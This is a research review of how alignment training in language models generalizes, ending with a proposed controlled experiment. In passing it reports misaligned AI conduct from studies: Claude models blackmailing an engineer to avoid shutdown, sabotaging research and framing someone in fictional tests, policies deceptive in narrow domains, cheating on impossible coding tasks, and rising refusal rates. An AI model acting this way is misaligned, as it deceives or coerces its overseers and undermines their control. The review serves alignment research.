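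A model can learn to limit a behavior to a condition but learn that condition imprecisely. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behavior or excuses it, hoping that the model won't show the behavior once the instruction is removed. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that would otherwise lead GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models never or almost never made the claim without a system prompt, but they made it nearly every time with the training instruction. They also made it at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which suggests that they had learned a condition closer to "the prompt mentions unexpected characters" than to the instruction's meaning.

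Tying bad behavior to a made-up word doesn't keep it confined to that word. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that had learned to associate bad behavior with an invented token for a kind of quarantine. After fine-tuning on risky advice, prompts that omitted the token but put the assistant in "quarantine mode" raised misalignment from 21% to 51% on questions like those in training, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43%. To confine the behavior to the exact token, a model would need to distinguish the token from related ideas, and the risky advice doesn't appear to have required that.

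With suitable examples, developers can nevertheless train a model to follow quite arbitrary combinations of conditions. The models in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) learned from transcripts of several policies, each with its own behavior on each kind of task. Reinforcement learning then favored the policies that earned the most reward on the training tasks. A policy that was honest on all of those tasks but deceptive about insurance would have earned exactly as much reward as one that was honest about insurance too.

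## Training on general principles compared with detailed rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that models trained on broad principles or traits behave better in situations unlike their training examples. This is roughly what we would expect if compact constraints generalize more reliably. But none of the studies described here measured description length, and a broad principle usually differs from a list of rules in more than its length.

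### One principle about the good of humanity

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of replacing people's judgments with those of a model that applies written principles. One model writes two replies to a question, and a second, the feedback model, picks the better reply according to a principle. Researchers train a preference model on these choices to score replies, then use its scores as the reward when they train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

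The detailed version targeted five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, insistence on having an identity, and a taste for risk. The researchers wrote four principles for each trait. The general version asked only which reply was better for humanity, but it worded the question in nine ways, such as which reply someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The "single principle" therefore consisted of nine sentences, compared with 20 in the detailed version.

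In the cleanest comparison, two preference models with 175 billion parameters learned from the same questions and pairs of replies, and differed only in whether the replies were labeled using a general principle or detailed ones. On nine tests closely related to the five traits, the general model nearly matched the detailed one for some traits. It did poorly on self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because that trait has little obvious connection to the good of humanity. The general model did better on two broader tests of harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. Another preference model, trained using the general principle and a wider set of 97,706 questions, detected harmful replies better than one trained on human judgments of harm.

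The principles must explain the difference between the first two models, since nothing else changed. But the principles differed in content as well as length. Insulting a user is bad for people and has nothing to do with an AI's desire for power, so the general principle covers insults and the detailed ones don't. A list of 50 detailed principles, including one about insults, might have worked as well as the general one.

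The preference model also has access only to the labels that the feedback model produced with the principle, not to the principle itself. As *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out, a single preference can rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons. So the labels produced with a five-word principle can take thousands of bits to describe, and one simple rule can predict the labels produced with a long list of principles.

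One such simple rule might be that an AI has no desires or opinions. This rule is about as short as the intended principle, and it would fit many of the preference model's training labels because the questions were meant to bring out an AI's problematic desires. Assistants trained on the general principle expressed much less interest in power or survival, but they also declined to give opinions on almost anything. When asked whether it would say that people should welcome immigrants, one replied that AI systems shouldn't express opinions on such issues. An assistant whose preference model had seen no examples of helpfulness became evasive after about 250 steps of training. When the preference model was also trained on those examples, crowdworkers judged the assistant nearly as harmless as one trained on principles that addressed harmful replies directly.

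The general principle worked on the trait tests only in the largest of five sizes of preference model, with a sharp improvement between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. Perhaps only the largest model had the concepts that make the rule short. However, performance improved similarly with the detailed principles, so the result isn't specific to short principles.

Detailed principles gave finer control over specific harms. Kundu and colleagues also warn that a general principle leaves its interpretation to the model, so a model that seems robustly harmless may fail unpredictably. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise notes that a principle can be more widely applicable but less transparent because it is vague. Behavior learned from such a principle may generalize widely but in ways that are hard to predict.

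### Showing the reasons for good behavior

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on examples of good behavior with training on examples that also explained the behavior. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In three such tests, a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across the three.

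| Further training | Approximate size, tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The first training set had about 10,000 transcripts, and in every one the assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. To make the responses include more reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt when generating them with a model, then deleted the instruction before training. In one resulting transcript, the assistant declined to alter performance data, explained that doing so would falsify records, and proposed objecting to an unfair comparison through proper channels. Without the instruction, the assistant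 refused just as firmly but reasoned less about its obligations.

An explanation helps to show which rule lies behind an action. A refusal to blackmail an engineer fits "act ethically", but also "never threaten engineers" and "do not interfere with your replacement". If eight such rules fit the refusals equally well, an explanation that singles out one of them adds 3 bits of information. Transcripts that explain a long rule, such as "be honest except about insurance in three towns", would also make that rule easier to learn. The improvement from 15% to 3% may therefore come from more information per example, or from better responses generally, and doesn't show that compact rules have an advantage.

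The number of examples doesn't seem to be the cause, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set. The best instruction was also the longest, and it combined ideas about transparency, social norms, deception and uncertainty that other instructions covered one at a time. This is a slight reason to doubt that brevity was what mattered, although the instructions also differed in content.

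The advice data are more relevant to the claim about reach. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the assistant only gives advice. Although these conversations are much less like the tests, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior. If every training example involves an assistant facing a trap, the rule "behave well when the situation looks like this trap" fits them all. That rule is less useful for giving varied advice, so the model may have had to learn something more general.

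However, the quality of the responses made a large difference. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have, and rewrote the response to fit. Training on data made without this step reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 19%, while data made without an earlier step that improved the users' questions reduced it to 2%. The drafts and the rewritten responses were meant to follow the same constitution, so the length of that document can't explain the difference. The hypothesis could still account for it if the drafts followed the constitution inconsistently, since each inconsistency would act as an exception and make the rule behind the data longer. But nobody measured how consistent they were, and a simpler explanation is that the rewritten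 responses were better.

### Documents about a model's character

Kutasov and colleagues also had language models write documents about the constitution in the style of ordinary pre-training text, then trained models on them. Training on these documents and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

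Millions of tokens about a model's character make a long description, but they could make a compact rule possible later. The researchers reasoned in part that if a model has a detailed picture of Claude's character, fine-tuning on some of that character's traits might bring out the rest. If this is right, the documents would define "Claude" at length, and fine-tuning would then need only a short pointer to that definition.

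The evidence for this reading is mixed. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also tended to blackmail less, but these models differed in how much document training they received, which may have improved both recall and behavior. After training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so a model can know about the character without fully adopting it. Before any of this training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, as if its good behavior depended partly on the name.

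In one experiment, more varied data helped even though the constraint stayed the same. The researchers took reinforcement-learning tasks built around harmful requests, kept the users' messages unchanged, and added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts. Although the model never needed the tools, its behavior in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

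### Documents about aligned and misaligned AI

Training on documents had much weaker effects in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and later training for particular skills or behavior. The researchers started with a pre-trained model similar in size to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs chose the aligned action, and another on the same number of documents in which AIs chose the misaligned one. They gave a third copy no midtraining. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

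On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copy trained on aligned documents scored highest and the copy trained on misaligned documents scored lowest, as expected. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. These two copies scored similarly on five of seven chat tests. The copy trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on all seven. When the models had to act as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, average scores didn't differ significantly among the three.

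OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may have helped by making alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. This fits a description-length account fairly well. "Deceive your overseers" and "do not deceive your overseers" use the same concepts and differ only by a negation. Documents about either could make those concepts more common in the model's training data and so shorten their labels. If a concept went from one use in a million to one in a thousand, its label would shrink from about 20 bits to 10.

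But the bad behavior would become shorter to describe by the same amount, so salience alone doesn't explain why the models behaved better instead of worse. Scores on six of the seven chat tests rose during reinforcement learning, and one of OpenAI's conjectures is that salient concepts help a model learn desirable tendencies more efficiently at that stage. The model that skipped midtraining wasn't trained on any substitute documents, so 340 million tokens of unrelated articles and stories might have helped too. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognizing tests. Salience doesn't explain the multiple-choice results either, because those did depend on what the AIs in the documents had done.

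These documents also included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative action, so adding reasons doesn't guarantee broad generalization. Anthropic's documents were about a specific character and a constitution, and its later training included some harmlessness data. Any of these differences could explain its stronger results.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

Emergent misalignment has a positive counterpart, in which training on good behavior in one area improves behavior elsewhere. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested for this effect in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations that called for them in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement-learning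 data. They trained a baseline model on standard data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations that weren't part of its training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. In a stricter test, the researchers used only conversations about health for the 5%, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. The scores below come from evaluations outside health, and higher scores are better.

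| Evaluation | Baseline | Health conversations only |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The model trained on health conversations behaved better when writing code, as though it had learned "be honest" without the condition "about health". The selection claim predicts this result if "be honest" is shorter than "be honest about health". However, the model had presumably learned something about honesty before this training, so the training may have strengthened an existing tendency instead of selecting a new rule.

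Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same mixed-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the beneficial traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. So the variety and difficulty of the conversations can't explain the gains by themselves.

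The rewards could still have been better or more informative for reasons unrelated to compactness. Each conversation came with its own criteria for what a good response should do and which failures it should avoid. In that sense, the model trained on detailed rules for individual cases, all derived from a few broad traits. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing it with a model trained on equally detailed criteria that were not derived from a common trait, and the study did not include one.

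The model may also have partly learned a shortcut, "be cautious". Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so more frequent refusals can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers suggest that behavior relevant to alignment may be "relatively low-dimensional", meaning that a few underlying tendencies drive the results of many different tests. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107, but a single component accounted for 28.2% of the variation, more than chance would produce. However, low-dimensional behavior doesn't necessarily have a short description, as with the direction for "giraffe".

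Two tests examined whether the effects of trait training persist. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the baseline's average score on health and mental-health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. The trait-trained model also held up better after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. Its score for general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. Because of that difference in training, a large amount of standard reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Neither test compared a compact constraint with a longer one.

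### Five values in OpenAI's Model Spec

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, under five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions "don't explicitly address" a situation. This is close to the reach claim, but OpenAI presents it as a design goal, not an experimental result.

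Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, and that the company concedes its models don't yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI also kept a good deal of detail. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions, and new guidance on context, oversight and human agency. Grouping a long set of rules under five headings may not make it much shorter.

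In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example can't help a model choose among plausible readings of "care" or "human agency" if they all give the same answer, just as the ten thousand honest conversations can't help it choose between the two honesty rules they fit.

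## Rival explanations and the design of a fair test

Suppose a model trained on "do not deceive the user" stays honest in unfamiliar situations, and a model trained on a list of narrower rules does not. The first rule may have worked better because it is short. But there are other possible explanations. The model may represent honesty much as it represents many other good behaviors, or the concept may have been common in the pre-training text. The honest examples may have covered more kinds of situation, or each example may have carried more information. Most experiments on broad traits and general principles fit at least two of these explanations, so a fair test needs cases where their predictions differ.

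### Similarity inside the model

Training on one behavior may strengthen others that the model represents with similar activations. Similarity depends on both the trained behavior and the tested one, while description length is a property of a single rule. Suppose developers train a model to answer cooking questions in rhyme. "Answer in rhyme" is short, so description length predicts that the model will also rhyme about tax law, while similarity predicts fewer rhymes the further a question is from cooking. Similarity also predicts that behavior will spread to cases the rule doesn't cover. For example, an assistant trained never to reveal a customer's address might stop giving out the public library's address.

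The earlier finding that emergent misalignment fades with distance from the training prompts supports the similarity explanation. The relevant similarity seems to be inside the model, and it can differ from similarity in the wording of the data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a way to forecast side effects without fine-tuning the model. In a task about pandas, the method predicted a rate of 23.2% for a behavior that reached 63.4% after fine-tuning. That is a large underestimate, but checks based on keywords and meaning predicted 0%.

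### The October 2026 study of 66 values

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026) measured how training a model on one value changes its adherence to others. The study used 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding, and withholding personal opinions on contested politics.

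The study used two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned from 5,000 generated conversations that followed one value. In direct preference optimization, it learned from 4,000 pairs of responses to favor the one that better fit the value. Only 49 values had enough preference data, so the comparison covers those 49, each trained with both methods on each of four base models, for a total of 392 fine-tuned models.

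The researchers then tested every model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. To measure the effect of fine-tuning on each value, they divided any gain by the distance from the base model's score to 1, and any loss by the base model's score. If the base model scores 0.60, for example, a rise to 0.70 gives a result of 0.25, and a fall to 0.45 gives −0.25.

To predict these results before training, Liu and colleagues had the base model write responses that supported each value and responses that opposed it. They averaged the difference in activations to get one vector per value, then compared the vectors of every pair. The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the observed spread from one value to another, while similarity between the written descriptions of the values had a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the text of the responses did better than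 comparing descriptions, but worse than comparing activations.

No similarity measure could have scored above 0.89 on these data, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might improve caution more than training on caution improves honesty. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 leaves about four fifths of the variation in ranks unexplained.

The similarities themselves agreed across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is better evidence than the photograph and caption experiments that models represent values similarly, although all of these models learned from human text. It also makes description length harder to test. If ordinary models have nearly the same concepts, a rule that is short for one will usually be short for the others, so researchers have to create models whose concepts differ.

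The study doesn't test whether description length predicts spread. The researchers had a language model rewrite each value as a phrase of 10 to 25 words, so written length barely varied, and they didn't measure how many bits it takes to specify each value to a model. The figure of 0.05 shows that similarity in meaning between descriptions doesn't predict spread, so it isn't evidence that brevity is unimportant. A value's description length could explain why some values spread further than others on average, but it can't explain why training on one value improves some of the other 65 values more than the rest. The existing results would allow a first look at the average effect if someone measured the bits for each of the 49 values and compared them with that value's average effect on the other values.

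Liu and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen-3-8B, on 64 sets of six values. They called a set coherent if its values had similar activations. To test robustness, they inserted a response that violated the set into a conversation, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on more coherent sets returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When coherence was calculated from descriptions instead of activations, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant.

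Description length might predict this result too. Six unrelated values take six labels, or 96 bits in the imaginary model. If all six are aspects of one trait that has eight aspects, they take one label for the trait and six choices among eight, or 16 + 6 × 3 = 34 bits. But similar values also reinforce each other in training. A model trained on a coherent set gets 12,000 examples of roughly the same tendency, while a model trained on an incoherent set gets 2,000 examples of each of six different tendencies. The study can't separate these explanations. It also applied pressure through conversation, so it doesn't show whether coherent sets survive further training.

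### Frequency, coverage and information

Models represent a concept more simply when it is common in their pre-training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. For some relations, a single linear map turns a model's activations for the first name in any pair, such as the country, into those for the second. The more often the two names appeared together in pre-training, the more reliably such maps could control the model's answers (a correlation of 0.82). OLMo-7B consistently had good maps for relations whose pairs appeared together at least 1,000 times on average, while the smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000.

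Frequency is a likely cause of short descriptions as well as a rival explanation for how a rule generalizes, since an efficient code would give common concepts shorter labels. The two explanations can make different predictions for rules that combine several concepts. Suppose a common concept has a 10-bit label and a rare one has a 20-bit label. A rule made of three common concepts takes 30 bits, and a rule made of the rare concept alone takes 20. If familiarity determines which rule a model learns, it should learn the 30-bit rule, and if description length does, it should learn the 20-bit rule.

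Making good behavior more common in the pre-training data isn't enough to stop bad behavior from spreading after fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training data contained different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. These differences affected how the models behaved before fine-tuning, but all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three sets of bad advice. This is only weak evidence against frequency as an explanation, because the pre-training data for all four presumably included plenty of text about reckless people.

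Coverage is how many kinds of situation the training examples include. If coverage determines how far a rule generalizes, then adding varied examples should make a long rule generalize as far as a short one. *Internalized Experience* (2026) shows how to vary coverage alone. Its models learned the rules of tasks from recorded sequences of actions. The researchers increased the number of distinct situations while keeping the types of action, sequence length and number of training steps the same.

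Variety in training data can have a large effect even when the content is harmless. In Nadaf's four-domain experiment, bad advice raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the same amount of equally varied harmless data raised it by 115. But judges rated only 1.0% of answers as misaligned after training on the harmless data, far fewer than after the bad advice. A fair test therefore needs a control that uses equally varied harmless data, and it should measure behavior as well as probabilities.

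The last rival explanation is that generalization depends on how much information each example contains. Examples that give reasons for their verdicts contain more, as in Anthropic's study of training with reasons. If so, a long rule taught with reasons should generalize better than a short rule taught with verdicts alone. This explanation gives no reason to expect a model to prefer the shorter of two rules when every example fits both equally well, because the examples then contain no information about which rule is right.

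### Two models and one ambiguous dataset

One existing experiment comes close to the test needed for this hypothesis. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. Under the "Coin" rule, the AI minimizes costs. Under the "Charter" rule, it considers the runs in a fixed order, excludes unqualified crews, and picks the crew with the fewest runs that year, with three tie-breakers. The Charter rule takes far more words to write out in English.

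One copy of GLM-4.5-Air was trained on about 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, and another on about 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow Coin. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, in all of which the two rules gave the same answer. When the rules disagreed, the first copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second followed Coin 92% of the time. A model can therefore learn the Charter even though it is much longer in English than Coin. This fits the hypothesis if the documents had given the model a short way to refer to the Charter.

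However, the documents also described who follows each rule and included many demonstrations, so they taught a motive along with a concept. One rule was much more frequent than the other. Nobody measured either rule's length before fine-tuning, and most conditions had only one run.

Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the other rule reduced the first copy's rate of following the Charter from 90% to 13% and the second copy's rate of following Coin from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues present this as evidence that midtraining is brittle, but a learner that minimizes description length should also switch. The 164 examples are exceptions to the original rule, and listing them among 8,192 examples takes about 1,150 bits. The rival rule fits every example, so the original rule would have to be more than 1,150 bits shorter to remain the better description. The information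 explanation also predicts the switch, because only those 164 examples distinguish the rules.

Another result fits the hypothesis less well. The Charter has seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples required only five of them. If the model had learned "follow the Charter" as a single pointer, it should have followed the other two as well. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had read unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. In a separate experiment with an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning went on. Perhaps the models had learned the clauses separately rather than as one concept.

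### A pair of rules for a cleaner test

A cleaner test could use two invented words for parcels at a fictional post office. A parcel is "tarn" if it is heavy or foreign but not both, and "movel" if it is fragile or late but not both. An assistant must decide which parcels to hold, and the candidate rules are "hold tarn parcels" and "hold movel parcels". Their definitions have the same logical form, so neither is shorter in English.

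| Parcel | Tarn | Movel | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, domestic, fragile, on time | Yes | Yes | Training |
| Heavy, foreign, sturdy, on time | No | No | Training |
| Heavy, domestic, sturdy, on time | Yes | No | Testing |
| Light, domestic, fragile, on time | No | Yes | Testing |

Four yes-or-no properties make 16 kinds of parcel. Researchers would train on the eight kinds where the rules agree and test on the eight where they disagree. No single property predicts the verdict among the training parcels, which excludes the simplest shortcuts. Two other rules also fit the training parcels, but they are easy to detect because "hold parcels that are both tarn and movel" would release all eight test kinds, and "hold parcels that are either tarn or movel" would hold them all.

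A rule about whether to hold a parcel barely involves values, so if the experiment worked, researchers would have to repeat it with rules that do, such as rules about what information an assistant may share and with whom.

### Giving two models different concepts

The researchers would start with two copies of one pre-trained model. They would train one, the tarn copy, further on documents that use "tarn" consistently, perhaps by mentioning that tarn parcels have yellow labels and go on the left-hand shelf. These documents would use "movel" just as often, but for parcels chosen at random, so the copy would learn the word without a usable concept. For the other, the movel copy, the researchers would swap the roles of the two words. They would leave out of all the documents which parcels to hold, because including that would teach the rule along with the concept.

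This matches the two words for frequency, which researchers could check by counting how often terms occur together in the same training sequence, as Merullo and colleagues did. It also follows a control in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026). They trained small models on facts about 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The fine-tuning questions never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test questions did. Giving the models each city's true coordinates throughout training raised accuracy on the test questions from 17% to 90%. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities gave the models just as much consistent information, but accuracy stayed at 17%, so the improvement depended on the information having the right structure.

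After giving both copies the same brief instruction training, researchers would measure each rule's length. A measure based on learning speed would partly include the result they are trying to predict, so they should instead search for the prompt with the fewest bits that makes a copy apply the rule correctly to 99% of parcels of all 16 kinds. In the imaginary model, "hold" and "tarn" take 32 bits, while "hold", "exactly one of", "heavy" and "foreign" take 64. The tarn rule should therefore take about 32 bits for the tarn copy and 64 for the movel copy, and the movel rule should show the reverse pattern. Both copies should get the same search effort, because the shortest prompt found gives only an upper bound on a rule's length. If the measured lengths don't reverse between the copies, the manipulation has failed and the experiment should stop.

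### What each explanation predicts

To test the selection claim, researchers would fine-tune both copies on the same 2,000 parcels, in the same order, with bare verdicts. Let s be the share of test parcels on which a copy follows the tarn rule. The main result is the difference

$$E = s_{\text{tarn copy}} - s_{\text{movel copy}}.$$

If heaviness were easier to notice than fragility, s would rise in both copies, and the effect would largely cancel out in E, the difference between them. For example, if s is 0.80 in the tarn copy and 0.30 in the movel copy, E is 0.50, and the average s of 0.55 shows a slight general preference for the tarn rule.

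Testing the reach claim requires a separate set of runs. The researchers would train each copy on parcels of all 16 kinds, with verdicts from one rule, so that the examples fully determine the rule. They would then test each copy in less familiar settings.

| Explanation | Choice between the rules when both fit | Reach of each rule when taught directly |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Each copy prefers the rule that is short for it | The short rule covers distant cases and stops at its own boundary |
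| Similarity | Possibly the same, if the tarn copy has similar activations for all tarn parcels | Behavior follows closeness to the training cases, even across the boundary |
| Frequency | No difference between the copies | Both rules reach equally far |
| Coverage | No difference between the copies | Both rules reach equally far |
| Information | No difference between the copies | Both rules reach equally far |

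Similarity to the training cases is the hardest rival explanation to exclude, because learning a concept probably makes a model's activations for its instances more alike. Researchers would therefore need to use activations recorded before fine-tuning to choose both distant cases that the rule covers, such as a heavy suitcase from a domestic flight, and close cases that it doesn't, such as a parcel described just like one in training except that it is foreign as well as heavy. A model that has learned the tarn rule should hold the suitcase and release the parcel. If it does the opposite, similarity is the better explanation.

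The test should also be able to show that a rival explanation is right. Researchers could double the frequency of one word, increase the number of distinct parcels without adding training steps, or add explanations to the verdicts, changing one thing at a time. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning worked better after an imbalanced pre-training curriculum than after a balanced one. The researchers used a check of this kind to see whether the result was robust. They varied the number of rules from 5 to 40 and also varied the number of distinct sentences, while always showing the model 1,200 sentences per epoch.

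Adding a few examples that contradict the short rule would give a sharper prediction. Among 2,000 examples, listing three exceptions takes about 30 bits and listing four takes about 39. If the short rule is 32 bits shorter than the other, four contrary examples should be enough to favor the longer rule. But four examples in 2,000 may well be too few to change what gradient descent learns. If it takes forty, the measured bits might still rank the rules correctly, but they would not be on the scale that the crossover formula requires.

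### Distance and further training

A copy may learn a long rule less thoroughly than a short one, and that alone would make the long rule seem to have less reach. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the more often a trait appears in the training domain, the more often it usually appears outside it. Researchers should therefore compare the rules at the same accuracy on ordinary parcels, even if one rule needs more training. They should also discard any evaluation in which at least a quarter of the responses are incoherent, as Mukherjee and colleagues did.

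The tests should then move away from the training data in steps fixed beforehand. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) explain why in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, using the philosopher Saul Kripke's function "quus". It gives the same answers as "plus" for numbers below 57 and 5 for anything else, so no test on numbers below 57 can distinguish the two. They also report that models which added almost perfectly at the lengths they trained on failed abruptly on longer numbers. A test only slightly beyond the training data can therefore make a model seem to have learned a rule that it hasn't.

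For the post office, the steps might start with parcels described in a new format, then move to hotel luggage, museum loans, and finally a task where the assistant has to look up an object's properties and act on them itself. The reach claim predicts that accuracy will fall more slowly for whichever rule is short for that copy.

To test persistence, researchers would train the same models further, some on unrelated conversations and some on parcels with contrary verdicts, and count how many examples it takes for adherence to fall halfway to chance. The new answers should match the old ones in length and format, since a mismatch in length seems to have caused some of the rapid realignment in earlier experiments. Researchers should also judge the models by their decisions, because after the 2% of contrary examples, the model that had read about the Charter mostly chose the cheapest crew but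 still discussed and endorsed the Charter about as readily as before.

The training method could change all of these results. Baines and colleagues found that documents about the Charter made a Gemma 4 model 34 percentage points more likely to follow it after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but only 8 points more likely after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. At least part of the test should therefore use both methods.

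### Adding and removing a concept

Comparing two copies shows whether generalization varies with length, but changing the concepts of a single copy is a stronger test of cause. Researchers could take the movel copy, teach it "tarn" by further pre-training, and then repeat the fine-tuning. The copy's measured length for the tarn rule should fall toward 32 bits, and it should follow the rule more often. A control copy would be trained on the same documents with "tarn" applied to random parcels.

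The experiment with an invented quarantine token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* gives some reason for optimism. When the token was absent, the 120-billion-parameter model that had learned its meaning gave risky advice less than half as often as a model that was fine-tuned with the same prompts but had never learned the meaning. But the result did not hold reliably for models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

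Teaching the concept may also fail. Yang and Park trained some models on data that never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere. Later training on exactly the missing relations didn't merge the models' two separate maps, and accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 11%. Pulling a model's activations toward those of a model with a single map worked. In another experiment, copying activations in this way raised two poor models' accuracy to 28% and 27%, while training them to match the better model's outputs left it at about 7%. Copying activations also helped Pythia-160M, a small language model, raising its accuracy on two-step questions from 22% to 40%. So if further pre-training doesn't shorten the tarn rule, researchers could then try copying activations from the tarn copy.

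Removing a concept cleanly is harder. Nadaf prevented emergent misalignment by removing a persona subspace during fine-tuning, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior. In the parcel experiment, a copy without the concept "tarn" should still be able to learn the tarn rule from enough unambiguous examples, because it still has the concepts "heavy" and "foreign". If it can't, the intervention has removed more than the concept. The control should remove directions that account for as much of the model's activity as the tarn directions do. Nadaf's control matched only the number of directions removed.

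Researchers also have to check that the concept stays removed. Nadaf tried to delete the persona by editing the weights of a finished model, but the same amount of steering as before brought the misalignment back. About 97% of the persona's directions had formed again in the space the edit was meant to clear.

### How many runs, and what to fix in advance

Yang and Park show that repeating only the fine-tuning can miss most of the variation in generalization between runs. They pre-trained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds. The final pre-training losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed questions after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30% accuracy, so an experiment with ten pre-training runs would have had a 43% chance of including at least one of them, and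 an experiment with 50 runs would have had a 94% chance.

The parcel experiment would start from a shared checkpoint, which may reduce this variation. Researchers should still repeat the concept-teaching stage with many seeds and treat each resulting copy as one observation, however many parcels it judges. Testing a single pair of copies on 10,000 parcels would measure those two copies' behavior precisely but provide very little evidence about the hypothesis.

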